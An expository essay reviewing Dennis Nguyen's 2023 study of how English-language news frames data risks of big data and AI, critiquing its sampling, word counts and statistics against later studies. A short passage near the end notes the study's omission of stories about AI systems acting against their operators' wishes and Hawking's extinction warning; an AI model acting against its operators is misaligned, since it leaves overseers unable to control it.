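# Dennis Nguyen on how news media frame the data risks of big data and AI

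## The study and its concept of a data risk

Dennis Nguyen's *How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data and AI* (2023) is a study of how newspapers and technology magazines frame "data risks", a term he introduces for harms of data-driven technology such as surveillance, biased algorithms, data theft and online disinformation. It appeared in Internet Policy Review, a journal on internet regulation, and draws on 5,423 articles that four English-language outlets ran between 2010 and 2021. Nguyen also asks whether such coverage could help people without technical training understand and debate these technologies.

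Nguyen is an assistant professor of Digital Literacy and Digital Methods at Utrecht University. He studies public debate about data-driven technology and what laypeople understand about it. His funded projects listed by the university include one on how users perceive risk.

### Big data, AI and datafication

Nguyen defines both technologies in his title loosely. Big data covers many forms of collecting and analysing data, on an enormous scale and in fine detail. AI is an umbrella term for algorithms that use large amounts of data to automate processes. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022), a companion study of the same four outlets, specifies that these systems learn from data and that they classify, recommend and make decisions. Because AI on this definition is one way of using data, Nguyen can treat both a leaked customer database and a racist hiring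 algorithm as data risks. He chose big data and AI because they are so visible in public debate, and he grants that they do not represent every technology where data risks matter. The newest articles in the study date from 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released.

Nguyen uses the term "datafication" throughout without defining it, but he cites Mejias and Couldry (2019), who in *Datafication* describe it as the quantification of human life through digital information, very often for economic value. In their account, datafication combines turning life into numbers with drawing value from those numbers, whether as advertising income or state control. They also insist that data result from somebody's decisions about what to record and what to leave out. The term goes back to a 2013 book by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, who distinguished it from digitisation. Photographing the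 pages of a book digitises them, while turning the photographs into text that a computer can index and search datafies them. Ordering a taxi through an app instead of hailing one on the street similarly datafies part of daily life, because it gives a company a record of the trip.

### Two kinds of news frame

Framing an issue means making some elements of a story more prominent, or salient, than others. Nguyen measures the salience of data risks by how many articles mention them. Researchers use several kinds of frame, and the difference between two of them affects how to interpret his results.

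Emphasis frames put different contexts of the same subject in the foreground. Suppose a city council buys facial recognition cameras for its police. One newspaper covers the vote, including which parties objected and who may look at the images. A science reporter explains how the software matches faces and how often it gets them wrong. A business writer leads with the vendor's contract. None of the three writers has yet said whether the cameras are a good idea.

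A valence frame presents the purchase mainly as a benefit or mainly as a drawback. A favourable story might describe the police finding a missing child within the hour, while an unfavourable one might describe the cameras logging everybody who walks to a demonstration. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded articles from three US dailies in this way, for benefits and for drawbacks. The two kinds of frame can occur in any combination, since a story about the council vote or the software can be favourable or unfavourable.

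The computer analysis in the 2023 study identifies only emphasis frames. It counts an article about cameras that contains the word "surveillance" as mentioning a data risk even if the writer goes on to praise the cameras, so a mention of a risk does not mean that the article is hostile.

### What counts as a data risk

Nguyen's definition of risk centres on the "potentially negative and harmful impacts" of big data and AI, which may be "intended, unintended, acknowledged, or downplayed". Combined with his account of how risks arise in public debate, this makes a data risk a potential or actual harm of collecting data and automating decisions with it, as public debate defines it. The definition covers harms that have already happened and harms that people only imagine for a vague future. It does not include a risk's probability or financial cost. Nguyen calls risks "fluid" because they appear,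 change and vanish as cultural norms, politics and scientific knowledge shift.

Most of the theory is in the last clause of the definition. Nguyen argues that data risks are man-made in two ways. People create them by using technology unethically, whether they mean to or not, and through the words, metaphors, contexts and associations with which they discuss it.

The claim that people cause data risks by how they talk about technology is less obvious than the claim that they do so by how they use it, but there are decent examples. One is the saying that data is the new oil. Mejias and Couldry quote the legal scholar Lauren Scholz, who objects that the metaphor "sidesteps evaluation of any misappropriation or exploitation". Oil comes from the ground, so a listener does not think to ask whom the data came from. Nguyen and Beijnon later argue in *The data subject and the myth of the 'black box'*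 (2024) that technology companies use the "black box" metaphor strategically, to make abuses of power look legitimate.

But what about a data leak that no outlet reports? It harms people all the same, and nobody has chosen any words for it.

The Netherlands had such a leak during the pandemic, at the municipal health services (GGD), which kept the records of people who had taken a Covid test. Remko Mooi of the firm Blueline Privacy describes the leak in *Dutch data scandal highlights structural problems around privacy compliance*. One of the two computer systems let employees export large sets of records without logging who did it. The records held names, addresses, social security numbers and test results. For months, people offered such data for sale in chat groups on Telegram and Snapchat. Several employees had pointed out the weaknesses, but executives ignored them. The broadcaster RTL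 reported the trade on 25 January 2021.

In December 2020 there was already a danger, and for some people a harm, because a stranger could shop for their medical details whether or not a newspaper knew about it. Public recognition came later, when worried citizens made so many calls that the data protection authority was hard to reach and the minister answered questions in parliament. Nguyen's claim about words is true if "risk" means a danger that a society has noticed, named and started to argue about. It is false if "risk" means the danger itself, because no choice of words put those records on Telegram. The first reading also fits his own definition better, since people can only downplay a harm that exists before they talk about it.

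Police arrested two employees, so the leak could be told as a crime story about them. Mooi calls that account naive and blames a general neglect of privacy law. Both accounts describe the same leak, but they differ on who ought to do something about it. The number of victims was also open to argument. *Netherlands court dismisses mass damage claims in data protection case*, by the law firm CMS, puts the number of people whose data had demonstrably been stolen at 1,250. The foundation that sued the government spoke of up to 6.5 million people who may be affected, according to *Dutch government sued for compensation over GGD Covid data theft* (NL Times, 2023). It wanted compensation for proven victims and for everyone who had to fear that their data had fallen into the wrong hands, according to a summary by de Rechtspraak (2026), the Dutch judiciary. CMS reports that the court dismissed the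 damages claim as insufficiently substantiated. Inspecting the GGD's servers would not settle whether the fear of a leak is itself a harm; people have to argue that out. Nguyen evidently found the case instructive too, as he and four colleagues later studied its coverage in *Utilizing computational methods for analysing media framing of organizational crises* (2024).

Nguyen had already made the general point in *Mediatisation and datafication in the global COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) that what counts as harmful is a cultural or political question. This seems truer of some harms than of others. Hardly anyone defends selling stolen test results, but users disagree about being tracked for advertising. Some see it as theft and others as a fair exchange for a free service, so the words used to describe it may determine whether the public sees a risk.

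People can also recognize a risk before harm occurs. Nguyen cites research by Laor and colleagues on the mobile game Pokémon GO, which set off a media panic in Israel about players' health and safety. He also cites a study of the German press by von Pape and colleagues, who traced changes in the coverage of privacy to events that could improve privacy, as well as to scandals.

Because Nguyen reads and counts news articles, he can observe only the recognition of data risks that reaches the news. An unreported leak does not appear in his data. If mentions of data theft go up from one year to the next, there may have been more thefts or more reporters looking for them, and he cannot tell which from the count alone.

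### Critical data literacy

Recognition interests Nguyen because of what readers might do with it. He defines critical data literacy as laypeople's conceptual knowledge of datafication and automation, together with their ability to form critical opinions about them. It has four parts:

- how data practices and algorithms affect individuals, for instance their privacy, their security and their chance of fair treatment by an automated system;
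- how organisations use data and AI to grow richer and more powerful, and what this does to fairness and openness in society;
- how citizens can protect themselves better from harmful data practices;
- how the consequences of big data and AI should come under democratic governance.

For a resident of the city with the new cameras, this means knowing that the software could mistake her for someone else, how the vendor benefits, how she can protect her own data, and who has the authority to remove the cameras. Nguyen says earlier writers mostly dealt with either the practical or the political side, and he wants to combine them. The camera example suggests why, since good password habits help against data thieves but don't stop a street camera from recording her, and the only real remedy for that is political.

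None of the four parts is skill with statistics. Nguyen's 2021 commentary included reading and interpreting data as a component of data literacy, and mentioned evidence that media audiences may not understand logarithmic charts of the pandemic, but the 2023 list omits that component. Nguyen and Hekman write that data literacy is "not limited to numeric expertise", and Sander (2020), in *What is critical big data literacy and how can it be implemented?*, similarly puts awareness and critical reflection ahead of skill in using data. A person can read a logarithmic chart without knowing who holds her test results. Data literacy should still include some numeracy, though. If the vendor advertises its cameras as 99 per cent accurate, a resident needs some arithmetic to work out how many innocent passers-by they would wrongly flag.

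Nguyen and Hekman cite a UK survey in which almost half of respondents had a relatively accurate understanding of AI, although many held distorted views of its impact. On privacy, Nguyen cites the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who holds that users are quite conscious of the risks of sharing data and weigh them almost constantly.

### Why study the news?

Nguyen's first reason is that news media help create a common forum for people who otherwise belong to separate communities, and so influence which technologies a society talks about and in what terms. He thinks this holds even if one does not believe that journalists have a duty to act as watchdogs. His second reason is that individual readers can learn facts and critical perspectives from the news and so become more literate about data.

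Nguyen does not argue against studying social media or policy papers, and he names both as material for a follow-up study. The companion study, by Nguyen and Hekman, comes closer to defending the use of news over social media. They concede that debates about new technology often start on social media, where experts outpace journalists, and that newspapers cannot match the detail of a Reddit discussion about cryptocurrency. But they point out that Julian Assange, Edward Snowden and Christopher Wylie, who all brought hidden information to light, relied on conventional news media to reach a broader public. News coverage did the same for the GGD leak in January 2021, turning a harm that a few people knew about into a risk that the country argued over. The news is therefore a sensible place to start a study of public recognition. Policy papers would add the harms that officials had recognised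 while newspapers were still ignoring them.

Nguyen nevertheless has four reservations about using the press as a source of evidence on data risks. One is that news organisations have a conflict of interest. The large online platforms disrupted the media business, and news organisations would benefit from stricter regulation of technology companies, so a newspaper that exposes Facebook is also writing about a rival. Even if such reports are accurate, finding that most stories blame platforms would be weak evidence that platforms do most of the harm.

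Another problem is sensationalism, which Nguyen notes is not uncommon in reporting on technology scandals. He adds that news media have not always portrayed the underlying problem and its scope accurately. He also points out that the press has lost its monopoly on public debate, because billions of people can now talk on social media, though platform companies control those spaces. The loss is only partial, since Vicsek and colleagues (2026) still regard news media as essential anchors of shared debate.

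The remaining reservation is that all four of Nguyen's outlets are American or British, and there is now good evidence that coverage varies with cultural setting. In *Reframing Datafication*, Paganoni and Becerra (2026) compared 836 English-language news articles on big data and AI with 826 Spanish-language ones, from 2019 to 2024. Corporate monitoring and police use of facial recognition were much more prominent in the English articles. The Spanish articles had more on European regulation, education and jobs, and only the English ones had the rivalry between the United States and China as a theme. An inventory compiled in the same way from newspapers in Madrid or Buenos Aires might well include less about surveillance and more about work.

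## How often the news mentions data risks

In Nguyen's sample, 47 per cent of the articles on AI and 46 per cent of those on big data mention a data risk. These percentages depend on which articles he collected and which words he counted, and some of those choices affect the results a good deal. A few of the printed numbers also contradict each other.

### Choosing the articles

Nguyen searched The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo for "big data", "artificial intelligence" and "A.I.", and found 17,813 articles. He writes of five outlets but names only these four. Many of the articles mentioned the technology only in passing, so he kept only those with a search term in the headline or at least three times in the text. That left 5,423 articles, fewer than a third. He checked a random 250 by hand and found that about 85 per cent were mainly about big data or AI. If that rate holds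 for the whole sample, roughly 800 of its articles are mainly about something else.

The counts mostly reflect coverage in one American newspaper, the New York Times, which supplied 3,095 of the articles, and one American magazine, Wired, which supplied 1,850. Together they supplied 91 per cent of the articles. The Guardian supplied 271 and Gizmodo 207.

The companion study makes this imbalance look odd. Nguyen and Hekman searched the same four outlets for articles on AI alone, from January 2010 to May 2021, and accepted articles with as few as two mentions in the text. They found 1,249 articles in The Guardian and 454 in The New York Times. The 2023 study, with its stricter rule, has 111 AI articles from The Guardian and 2,229 from The New York Times. A stricter rule can explain why The Guardian's number fell, though hardly by that much. Neither the rule nor the few extra months in the 2023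 study can explain why The New York Times's number rose almost fivefold. The two searches must have differed in some way that Nguyen does not explain, so his totals are not a sound basis for comparing how much attention the four outlets paid to AI.

### What the articles are about

Nguyen used topic modelling to find out in what contexts the outlets discussed these technologies. This statistical method identifies topics from words that tend to occur together. His version, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats a topic as a set of probabilities for words and an article as a mixture of topics. The computer adjusts the probabilities and mixtures until they fit the words in the articles. "Senate" and "election" might have high probabilities in one topic, and "neural" and "network" in another. A person still has to choose the number of topics and name them.

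Nguyen tried every number of topics from 2 to 20 and compared coherence scores, which estimate how easily a reader could make sense of the topics. Twelve topics scored highest, at 0.47. He regards the score as only a rule of thumb, so he also inspected the top ten words of each topic and some example articles. Two researchers labelled the topics separately and then agreed on common names.

Nguyen grouped the twelve topics into four themes. Politics is the largest, with 1,970 articles (36.3 per cent), followed by research (25.3 per cent), a mixed theme on society that includes healthcare, privacy and the arts (22.0 per cent), and platforms and products (16.3 per cent). The sizes depend partly on the grouping. For example, he put the topic "Tech Platforms and International Politics" under politics, but could as easily have put it under platforms. Politics would then fall to 31.9 per cent but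 still be the largest theme.

In the companion study, however, politics was the smallest of four groups, with 629 of 3,098 articles (20 per cent). Nguyen and Hekman used k-means clustering, which puts each article into a single group with others of similar vocabulary, and combined the resulting 14 groups into these four. Labels probably explain some of the difference between the studies, since the companion study has a separate group for economics, while one of the 2023 topics combines international politics with finance. The rise of politics over time is a more reliable finding than its rank. Nguyen reports that politics became more visible from 2016, and the companion study's group on governance grew from 2 articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019.

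Privacy and security were the only data risks prominent enough to appear in the names of topics. Algorithmic bias and online disinformation did not form their own topics, so measuring them required another method. Nguyen concludes that they appear as side aspects of stories about something else.

### Counting words as risks

Nguyen used the dictionary method, counting a risk as present whenever an article contained a word from a fixed list. He took the words from earlier research and his own reading of articles. "Surveillance" counted as a privacy risk, "racism" or "sexism" as bias, "data theft" as a cybersecurity risk, and "fake news" as information disorder, which covers misinformation, disinformation and true information spread to do harm. He published only examples from the list, so other researchers cannot repeat the count exactly.

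Two people then coded 250 randomly chosen articles by hand. Their agreement with each other and with the computer was decent, reaching 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If half of all articles mention some risk, an alpha of 0.80 means that two coders disagree on about a tenth of the articles, compared with about half if they guessed at random.

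But people and the computer can agree that an article mentions a risk even when that risk has nothing to do with data. For example, an article about a start-up might mention that its founder once sued an employer for sex discrimination, in a case that did not involve algorithms. Nguyen found that in about 15 per cent of cases, the words on the list did not directly concern big data or AI.

Nguyen does not adjust his results for false hits. He counts about 1,794 of the 3,817 AI articles, or 47 per cent, as mentioning data risks. If 15 per cent of those are false hits, about 1,525 remain, or 40 per cent of AI articles. The same correction lowers the share of big data articles from 46 to 39 per cent. The true drop may be smaller, because an article with two hits still counts if only one is false.

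The count may also be too low. Nguyen's list contains only words he already knew to look for, and he acknowledges that it may have missed other mentions. For example, a report that police arrested a man because software mistook his face for someone else's might never use the word "discrimination". Nobody has estimated how many such articles there are, so 40 per cent is a reasonable guess at the real share but not a lower limit.

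### The four risks compared

The table gives the number of articles that mention each risk, with their share of all articles on the same technology.

| Risk | AI articles (3,817) | Big data articles (1,606) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy invasion and surveillance | 764 (20.0%) | 475 (29.6%) |
| Data bias and algorithmic discrimination | 777 (20.4%) | 252 (15.7%) |
| Cybersecurity | 662 (17.3%) | 263 (16.4%) |
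| Information disorder | 315 (8.3%) | 77 (4.8%) |

The big data percentages here are based on a total of 1,606, the sum of the four outlets' contributions. Nguyen uses a total of 1,561 in his table of risks, so the shares there are slightly higher, such as 30.4 per cent for surveillance. In his text, he puts surveillance at 29.6 per cent, which is consistent with a total of 1,606.

Another slip could mislead readers more seriously. Nguyen says his graph of risks over time covers 2,518 AI articles that mention at least one risk. That would be 66 per cent of all AI articles, but he reports 47 per cent. The 2,518 is the sum of the AI column above, so it counts an article twice if it mentions both bias and surveillance. Only about 1,794 AI articles mention any risk, which makes an average of 1.4 risks each. Many evidently mention more than one, which is unsurprising because facial recognition,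 for example, can be used to watch people and can also misidentify them.

The number of AI articles that mention bias is within thirteen of the number that mention surveillance, a gap far too small to support a ranking given the errors in the word count. The differences between the two technologies are larger, with AI articles mentioning bias more often and surveillance less often than big data articles do.

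Nguyen tests both differences with the chi-square statistic, which measures how far the counts are from those expected if the technology made no difference. Across the sample, 19 per cent of articles mention bias. At that rate, about 305 of the big data articles should mention it, but only 252 do. He reports chi-squares of 29.33 for bias and 35.50 for surveillance. Recalculating them from his printed counts gives about 16 and 59, and using 1,561 as the total does not reproduce his figures either. All four values are above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the usual 5 per cent level, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either difference.

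False hits seem unlikely to explain the gaps between AI and big data articles. For the gap in bias to disappear, almost a quarter of the bias mentions in AI articles would have to be false and none of those in big data articles. The gap in surveillance is nearly ten percentage points, so false hits are even less likely to explain it.

Nguyen's explanation is that people's concerns changed as the technology developed. The early debate on big data was about privacy, specifically how much information organisations were collecting, and it led to attempts at stricter regulation in Europe. Organisations often use AI to make automated decisions about individuals, which can reproduce old inequalities or create new ones. This became more apparent once organisations started using the systems, and he describes it as the "discovery" of new risks.

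This is plausible, but the difference between the technologies may partly be a difference between periods. Big data attracted a lot of attention between 2010 and 2013, and the focus then moved to AI. Paganoni and Becerra describe AI as having replaced big data as the dominant technological concept in the news since 2018. Big data articles are therefore probably older on average, and in the early 2010s none of them mentioned bias. Perhaps journalists seldom mentioned bias in 2012 but often did in 2019, whatever technology they were writing about. Comparing AI and big data articles from the same year would help to settle this, but Nguyen tests only the totals for the whole period.

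### Changes over the years

The number of articles that mention a data risk rose over most of the period, and Nguyen concludes that technology news now gives these problems more attention. Part of the rise must come from the growing number of articles about AI. Part may also come from longer articles, which have more chances to contain a word from the list even if the journalists are no more worried than before. Nguyen and Hekman found that the average AI article grew from 1,003 words in 2010 to 1,394 in 2020.

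Vocabulary is a problem too, especially for information disorder. Nguyen notes that the expression "fake news" spread around the world with the 2016 US presidential election. An article from 2011 about lies on social media might have called them rumours or propaganda, and a word list built around later expressions could miss it. Some of the growth in this category may therefore come from wider use of the phrase. Journalists may still have become more critical, and the companion study found that the tone of AI coverage grew more negative, using a separate measure of positive and negative words. But these problems make the size of the change hard to judge.

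The end of the period is harder to interpret than its beginning. Nguyen writes that the number of articles dropped considerably after a peak in 2021. He also describes the sample as ending in 2021, so it could not show a later drop. Yet he labels his graph of themes "2010-2022" and cites an article from 2022 as an example of coverage, and the journal received his manuscript on 5 May 2022. The data therefore probably include the first few months of 2022, though he does not say so. If outlets kept publishing at the same rate, four months would contain only a third of a normal year's articles, so the graph would show a large drop anyway.

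Nguyen also reports that mentions of data risks began to fall in 2020. Incomplete data for 2022 could exaggerate the end of this decline but could not explain why it began. The decline is curious because the number of articles was still rising, but Nguyen gives no reason for it.

AI coverage peaked earlier in other counts, including the companion study, where the peak came in 2018. Vicsek and colleagues counted articles from 2010 to 2024 in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, using a news database that labels each article by its main subjects. They found little coverage of AI before 2016, a peak in 2019, a decline with some fluctuations, and a sharp surge in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT. Their series is the most useful of the three for judging the decline because it continues past the lull in which Nguyen's data end, and shows that newspapers had not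 lost interest in AI for good by 2022.

### Do other studies find the same ranking?

The companion study also used a dictionary of risk words. Nguyen and Hekman built it after reading 180 articles and checked it by hand on 210, with an alpha of 0.82. They report that 54.9 per cent of AI articles, or 1,761, mention a data risk. But 1,761 out of 3,098 is 56.8 per cent, so one of the numbers must be wrong. Either way, the share is higher than the 47 per cent in the 2023 study.

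A check by human readers comes from Vicsek and colleagues. Besides counting articles over the years, they selected 208 from July 2021 to June 2022 that dealt with AI in the headline or the first paragraph. Three graduate students coded these for 40 variables, including the kinds of harm or difficulty each article mentioned. Here are the shares of AI articles that mention each of Nguyen's four risks:

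| Risk | Nguyen | Nguyen and Hekman | Vicsek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 20.4% | 30.1% | 25% |
| Surveillance or privacy | 20.0% | 24.4% | 20% |
| Cybersecurity, crime and war | 17.3% | 20.0% | 10% |
| Information disorder | 8.3% | 9.0% | 9% |

The order is the same in all three columns. The agreement between the two dictionary studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share an author, four outlets and much the same method. It is still some evidence, because the mix of outlets was so different, with The Guardian supplying 40 per cent of the articles in one and 3 per cent of the AI articles in the other. The study by Vicsek and colleagues, who include Nguyen, is a more independent check, because two of its three newspapers appear in neither dictionary study and people coded the articles. It covers only 208 articles, and the gap between bias and surveillance is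 about ten articles, so it is best to treat the two as tied for first.

The methods' results differ most on cybersecurity. The students recorded crime, war and security problems in about 10 per cent of articles, roughly half the rate in the dictionary studies. This is probably because the students were looking for harms to which AI contributes, while a word list also picks up ordinary hacking mentioned in an article about AI.

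A bigger limitation is that a dictionary of four risks can rank only those four. The students could record other problems, and the most common was that AI did not work well enough, which they recorded in 53 per cent of articles. Concerns about power, regulation and oversight came next, at 27 per cent, ahead of bias. It is debatable whether poor performance is a data risk, but it was among the drawbacks that readers of these newspapers met most often. Fear of mass unemployment appeared in only five of the 208 articles.

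The ranking may also have changed since ChatGPT was released. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied online news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify 12,385 articles that reported harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. Privacy and security ranked second to last across all six countries. In the American articles, social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 37.3 per cent, malicious use in 31.1 per cent and discrimination or toxic content in 20.2 per cent.

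The categories differ from Nguyen's, so privacy may not have fallen as steeply as it appears. Malicious use includes both cyber-attacks and disinformation, and the model had to put each harm into a single category, so a government's abuse of facial recognition could have counted as malicious use instead of a breach of privacy. Paywalls and missing pages also kept Allaham and colleagues from retrieving most of the articles they had located, which probably excluded much of the subscription press that dominates Nguyen's sample. Their results do show that the leading category in recent coverage, which includes inequality and economic harm, has no counterpart in his dictionary.

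Even a perfect dictionary would measure only salience. Nguyen required three mentions of AI in the text, or one in the headline, to count an article as being about AI, but a single word was enough to count it as mentioning a risk. A product review that mentions "surveillance" once therefore counts as much as a long investigation of surveillance. Nguyen accepts that the computer analysis is insufficient on its own, and he drew 400 articles at random for close reading, 100 for each risk. A sample of 100 is about a quarter of the articles that mention information disorder but only about 8 per cent of those that mention surveillance.

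## How the news presents the four risks

For his close reading, Nguyen looked at each article's themes, framing and metaphors, and at how deeply it discussed the risk. He describes his findings and gives headlines as examples, but he does not count anything. When he writes that many articles mention privacy only in passing, he could mean thirty out of a hundred or eighty. He mentions a second reader for the topic labels and the word count, but not for the close reading. His descriptions are therefore best treated as an expert's impressions. They are most useful for comparing the risks, because journalists give each one different victims and culprits and make some harms much easier to picture than others.

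### Privacy invasion and surveillance

Nguyen defines this risk as the unsolicited collection of user data for economic or political purposes that users often don't know about. His examples include trackers hidden in apps, cookies, the copying of social media profiles without consent, and data leaks. Journalists present it as a problem for almost everyone. The culprits in the articles he cites are mostly large companies and sometimes governments. In 2018, for instance, Wired ran "Everything You Need to Know About Facebook and Cambridge Analytica", a lay reader's guide to the scandal over a political consultancy's use of Facebook data.

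News coverage is much less clear about what happens to the people whose data a company collects. Nguyen found that journalists described the harm vaguely even in articles about privacy scandals. The most concrete consequences they mentioned for ordinary users were usually manipulation on social media and targeted advertising. They were more specific about governments using surveillance for security and control.

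Nguyen thinks the harm is hard to illustrate for people outside minority groups, because it depends on circumstances and the person affected may never notice it. If an insurer raises a woman's premium because of data from her fitness app, she may not find out why. Vague reporting on such cases may simply be accurate. But in some privacy stories a reporter could find and interview the victims, such as the people whose Covid test results were for sale on Telegram. Vagueness is harder to excuse in a story about a leak like that than in one about cookies.

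### Data bias and algorithmic discrimination

This risk arises when automated systems rank or categorise people in ways that involve racism, sexism, ageism or discrimination against disabled people. Nguyen found four forms of it in the news:

- exclusion, where a technology works less well for some groups, as in Wired's "The Best Algorithms Still Struggle to Recognize Black Faces" (2019);
- disadvantage in classification, for example when recruitment software reproduces old biases against women and minorities;
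- policing, where systems for controlling a population single out some groups too often;
- mislabelling, as in "'Nerd,' 'Nonsmoker,' 'Wrongdoer': How Might A.I. Label You?" (The New York Times, 2019).

The same technical fault can appear under more than one of these headings. If software is bad at recognising dark-skinned faces, a Black man may be unable to unlock his phone, which is exclusion. If the police use the same software, they may arrest him for somebody else's crime.

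Journalists often make the harm of bias concrete by naming a system and the group it hurts. They also describe bias as a general danger that will grow as AI spreads, but are then vague about its effects. They tend to blame developers who do not realise how their systems affect different people, or government policies that discriminate. They trace both to the culture of the technology industry or a longer history of discrimination. Some are more hopeful and suggest that AI can overcome human bias. Nguyen's example is a 2017 New York Times article on start-ups redesigning the hiring process.

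Nguyen objects that the news treats bias mainly as a concern for minorities, although it affects the cohesion of society as a whole. A simpler objection is that his definition of bias includes sexism and ageism, and women are half the population and most people grow old. Still, journalists are right that the harm is unequal, since software that works poorly on Black faces is much less dangerous to white people than to Black people.

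### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the only one of the four risks that Nguyen defines by intent. It covers deliberate attacks on digital systems to steal things such as data and money or to cause damage. He divides it into cyberwar and cybercrime, which overlap but differ in the attackers' goals.

In stories about cyberwar, states usually attack other states. The coverage often concerns China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, as in "U.S. Fears Data Stolen by Chinese Hacker Could Identify Spies" (The New York Times, 2015). Journalists frequently present Chinese hacking as part of a larger conflict with the United States and the West. But Nguyen also cites a 2019 New York Times article about the Kremlin's response to a report of American hacking into the Russian power grid.

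Cybercrime includes data theft, extortion and vandalism, and its victims are individuals and organisations. Coverage of it can include practical advice, such as Wired's "Get a Password Manager. Here's Where to Start" (2018). That article's inclusion in a sample about big data and AI is puzzling. Its headline contains neither term, so one of them must have appeared at least three times in the text for the article to qualify. Nguyen also includes an article about drug dealing on the dark web, while conceding that such crimes need not involve taking or deleting data. Most online drug dealing would not count as a data risk by his own definition.

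News coverage blurs the line between privacy and security risks. Nguyen found that it portrays data collection for advertising as "almost criminal", and he cites a 2018 Wired article about a "location-sharing disaster". Tracking phones may be legal, but a journalist who compares the company doing it to a thief presents it as a security threat. This illustrates Nguyen's point that people create risks partly through their choice of words.

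### Information disorder

Nguyen describes misinformation, disinformation and related problems as forms of manipulation that exploit how social media and their algorithms distribute information. The coverage presents democracy as the victim, and several articles treat the threat as existential, including "The Week in Tech: Democracy Under Siege" (The New York Times, 2018). The main fear is that public debate will fragment and society will lose its cohesion. Journalists often hold the platforms responsible, but they also report on attempted remedies, such as YouTube's efforts against conspiracy theories.

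Nguyen argues that news reports often say little about whether fake news changes how people vote, or how real filter bubbles are, in which algorithms supposedly show people only opinions they already hold. Evidence that a false story reached a million people does not show that it changed their votes, because they may have ignored it or already agreed with it. Nguyen suspects that the press's tense dependence on social media platforms contributes to sensational reporting. He does not show that the effects are small, so the missing evidence is no reason to dismiss the danger.

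### Police facial recognition and other overlaps

The New York Times reported in 2019 on police cameras in Detroit under the headline "As Cameras Track Detroit's Residents, a Debate Ensues Over Racial Bias". The headline mentions both surveillance and bias, but Nguyen cites the article under bias. He also cites under bias an article about ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, using facial recognition to search state driver's licence databases, although searching every licence holder's photograph looks at least as much like surveillance.

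Other researchers have classified facial recognition differently. Paganoni and Becerra treat its use by police as part of a narrative about surveillance. In their study of six countries, Allaham and colleagues put the arrest of Porcha Woodruff in the category of discrimination. Police arrested her when she was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition tool flagged her as a suspect in a carjacking.

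The choice of category matters because each category suggests a different remedy. If the problem is bias, a city could buy software that recognises all faces equally well. This would protect people like Woodruff from false matches, but it would also make the cameras better at following everybody. If the problem is surveillance, the city could restrict when the police may search for a face, even with accurate software. A reader who has heard only about bias might think that better software solves the whole problem.

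Nguyen recognises that his categories overlap, and he complains that the news often leaves the links between them implicit. He wants people to understand how one risk can enable or worsen another. In Detroit, for example, cameras expose people who were never suspects to the software's mistakes. Privacy and information disorder are similarly linked, because manipulation on social media is both the clearest harm Nguyen found in privacy stories and how he defines information disorder.

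His complaint is plausible but hard to check, since he neither gives an example of an article that only implies a link nor says how many articles do. His word count cannot provide that number, because it would include "surveillance" and "racism" in the same article whether or not the writer had connected them.

### Risks missing from the list

Scholars also discuss the digital divide, cyberbullying and social media addiction, but Nguyen notes that these risks did not emerge as categories in his study. The digital divide, meaning unequal access to technology and its benefits, is close to the form of bias he calls exclusion. The other two have no obvious place in his list. He admits that the absence of these categories could be a sampling effect, and adds that some risks may be less newsworthy than others. His search terms are one likely cause, since a reporter could write about teenagers bullying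 a classmate on Snapchat without mentioning AI.

The way Nguyen chose articles for close reading may have hidden other risks. He says that the four categories emerged from reading articles by hand, but not how many he read before settling on them. He then drew his 400 articles only from those that mentioned one of the four. Roughly 2,900 of his 5,423 articles contain no word from his risk list, so he could not have selected them at that stage. A fifth risk could still have turned up beside one of the four, but he would have missed a risk that journalists usually discuss on its own.

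A fairly easy test would be to read 200 articles drawn at random from the whole sample. If 2 per cent of all articles discuss some missing risk, the chance that at least one of the 200 does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent.

Loss of control is a more surprising omission. Nguyen has no category for stories about an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes. He writes that discussions of risk in general concern a lack of control over possible consequences, but that broad sense also covers being unable to control where a leaked medical record ends up. An AI system acting against its operators' wishes is a specific danger. He cites "Will Artificial Intelligence Enhance or Hack Humanity?" (Wired, 2019) only as an example of journalism about the future.

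The fear was in the news long before ChatGPT. In a BBC interview in December 2014, for example, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full artificial intelligence could redesign itself ever faster and end the human race. Nguyen's word count would have included an article about that warning only if the article also contained a word for one of his four risks.

### Coverage since ChatGPT

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a method that could reveal new risks. They collected English-language articles from the same period as in their six-country study and used GPT-4o to summarise every negative impact of AI in them. It found 47,731 impacts in 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Two of the researchers then sorted 1,060 of these impacts by hand, starting from an existing list of risks based on government and company policies. They labelled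 impacts that did not fit the list "other" and looked for new categories for them, which added 16 categories.

GPT-4o sorted the rest. The table shows the share of the 16,312 articles that mention each risk, next to the closest of Nguyen's four categories. An article can mention several risks.

| Risk | Share of articles | Closest category in Nguyen's list |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 25.3% | None |
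| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% | Information disorder |
| Harm to thinking, emotions and relationships | 14.2% | None |
| Privacy violations | 13.6% | Privacy and surveillance |
| Bias and discrimination | 13.0% | Data bias |
| Dangerous or abusive content | 8.3% | None |
| Existential risk | 7.2% | None |
| Environmental harm | 1.9% | None |

Privacy and bias are still almost level, as they were in Nguyen's AI articles. Deception is now more common than either, whereas information disorder was the least common of Nguyen's four risks. Cybersecurity has no row of its own. Allaham and colleagues reported only six of their twelve broad categories because GPT-4o was too unreliable on the others, which include system and operational risks and power-related risks. Even for the six, the percentages are rough, because the researchers judged about 15 per cent of the model's labels to be plainly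 wrong when they compared them with their own.

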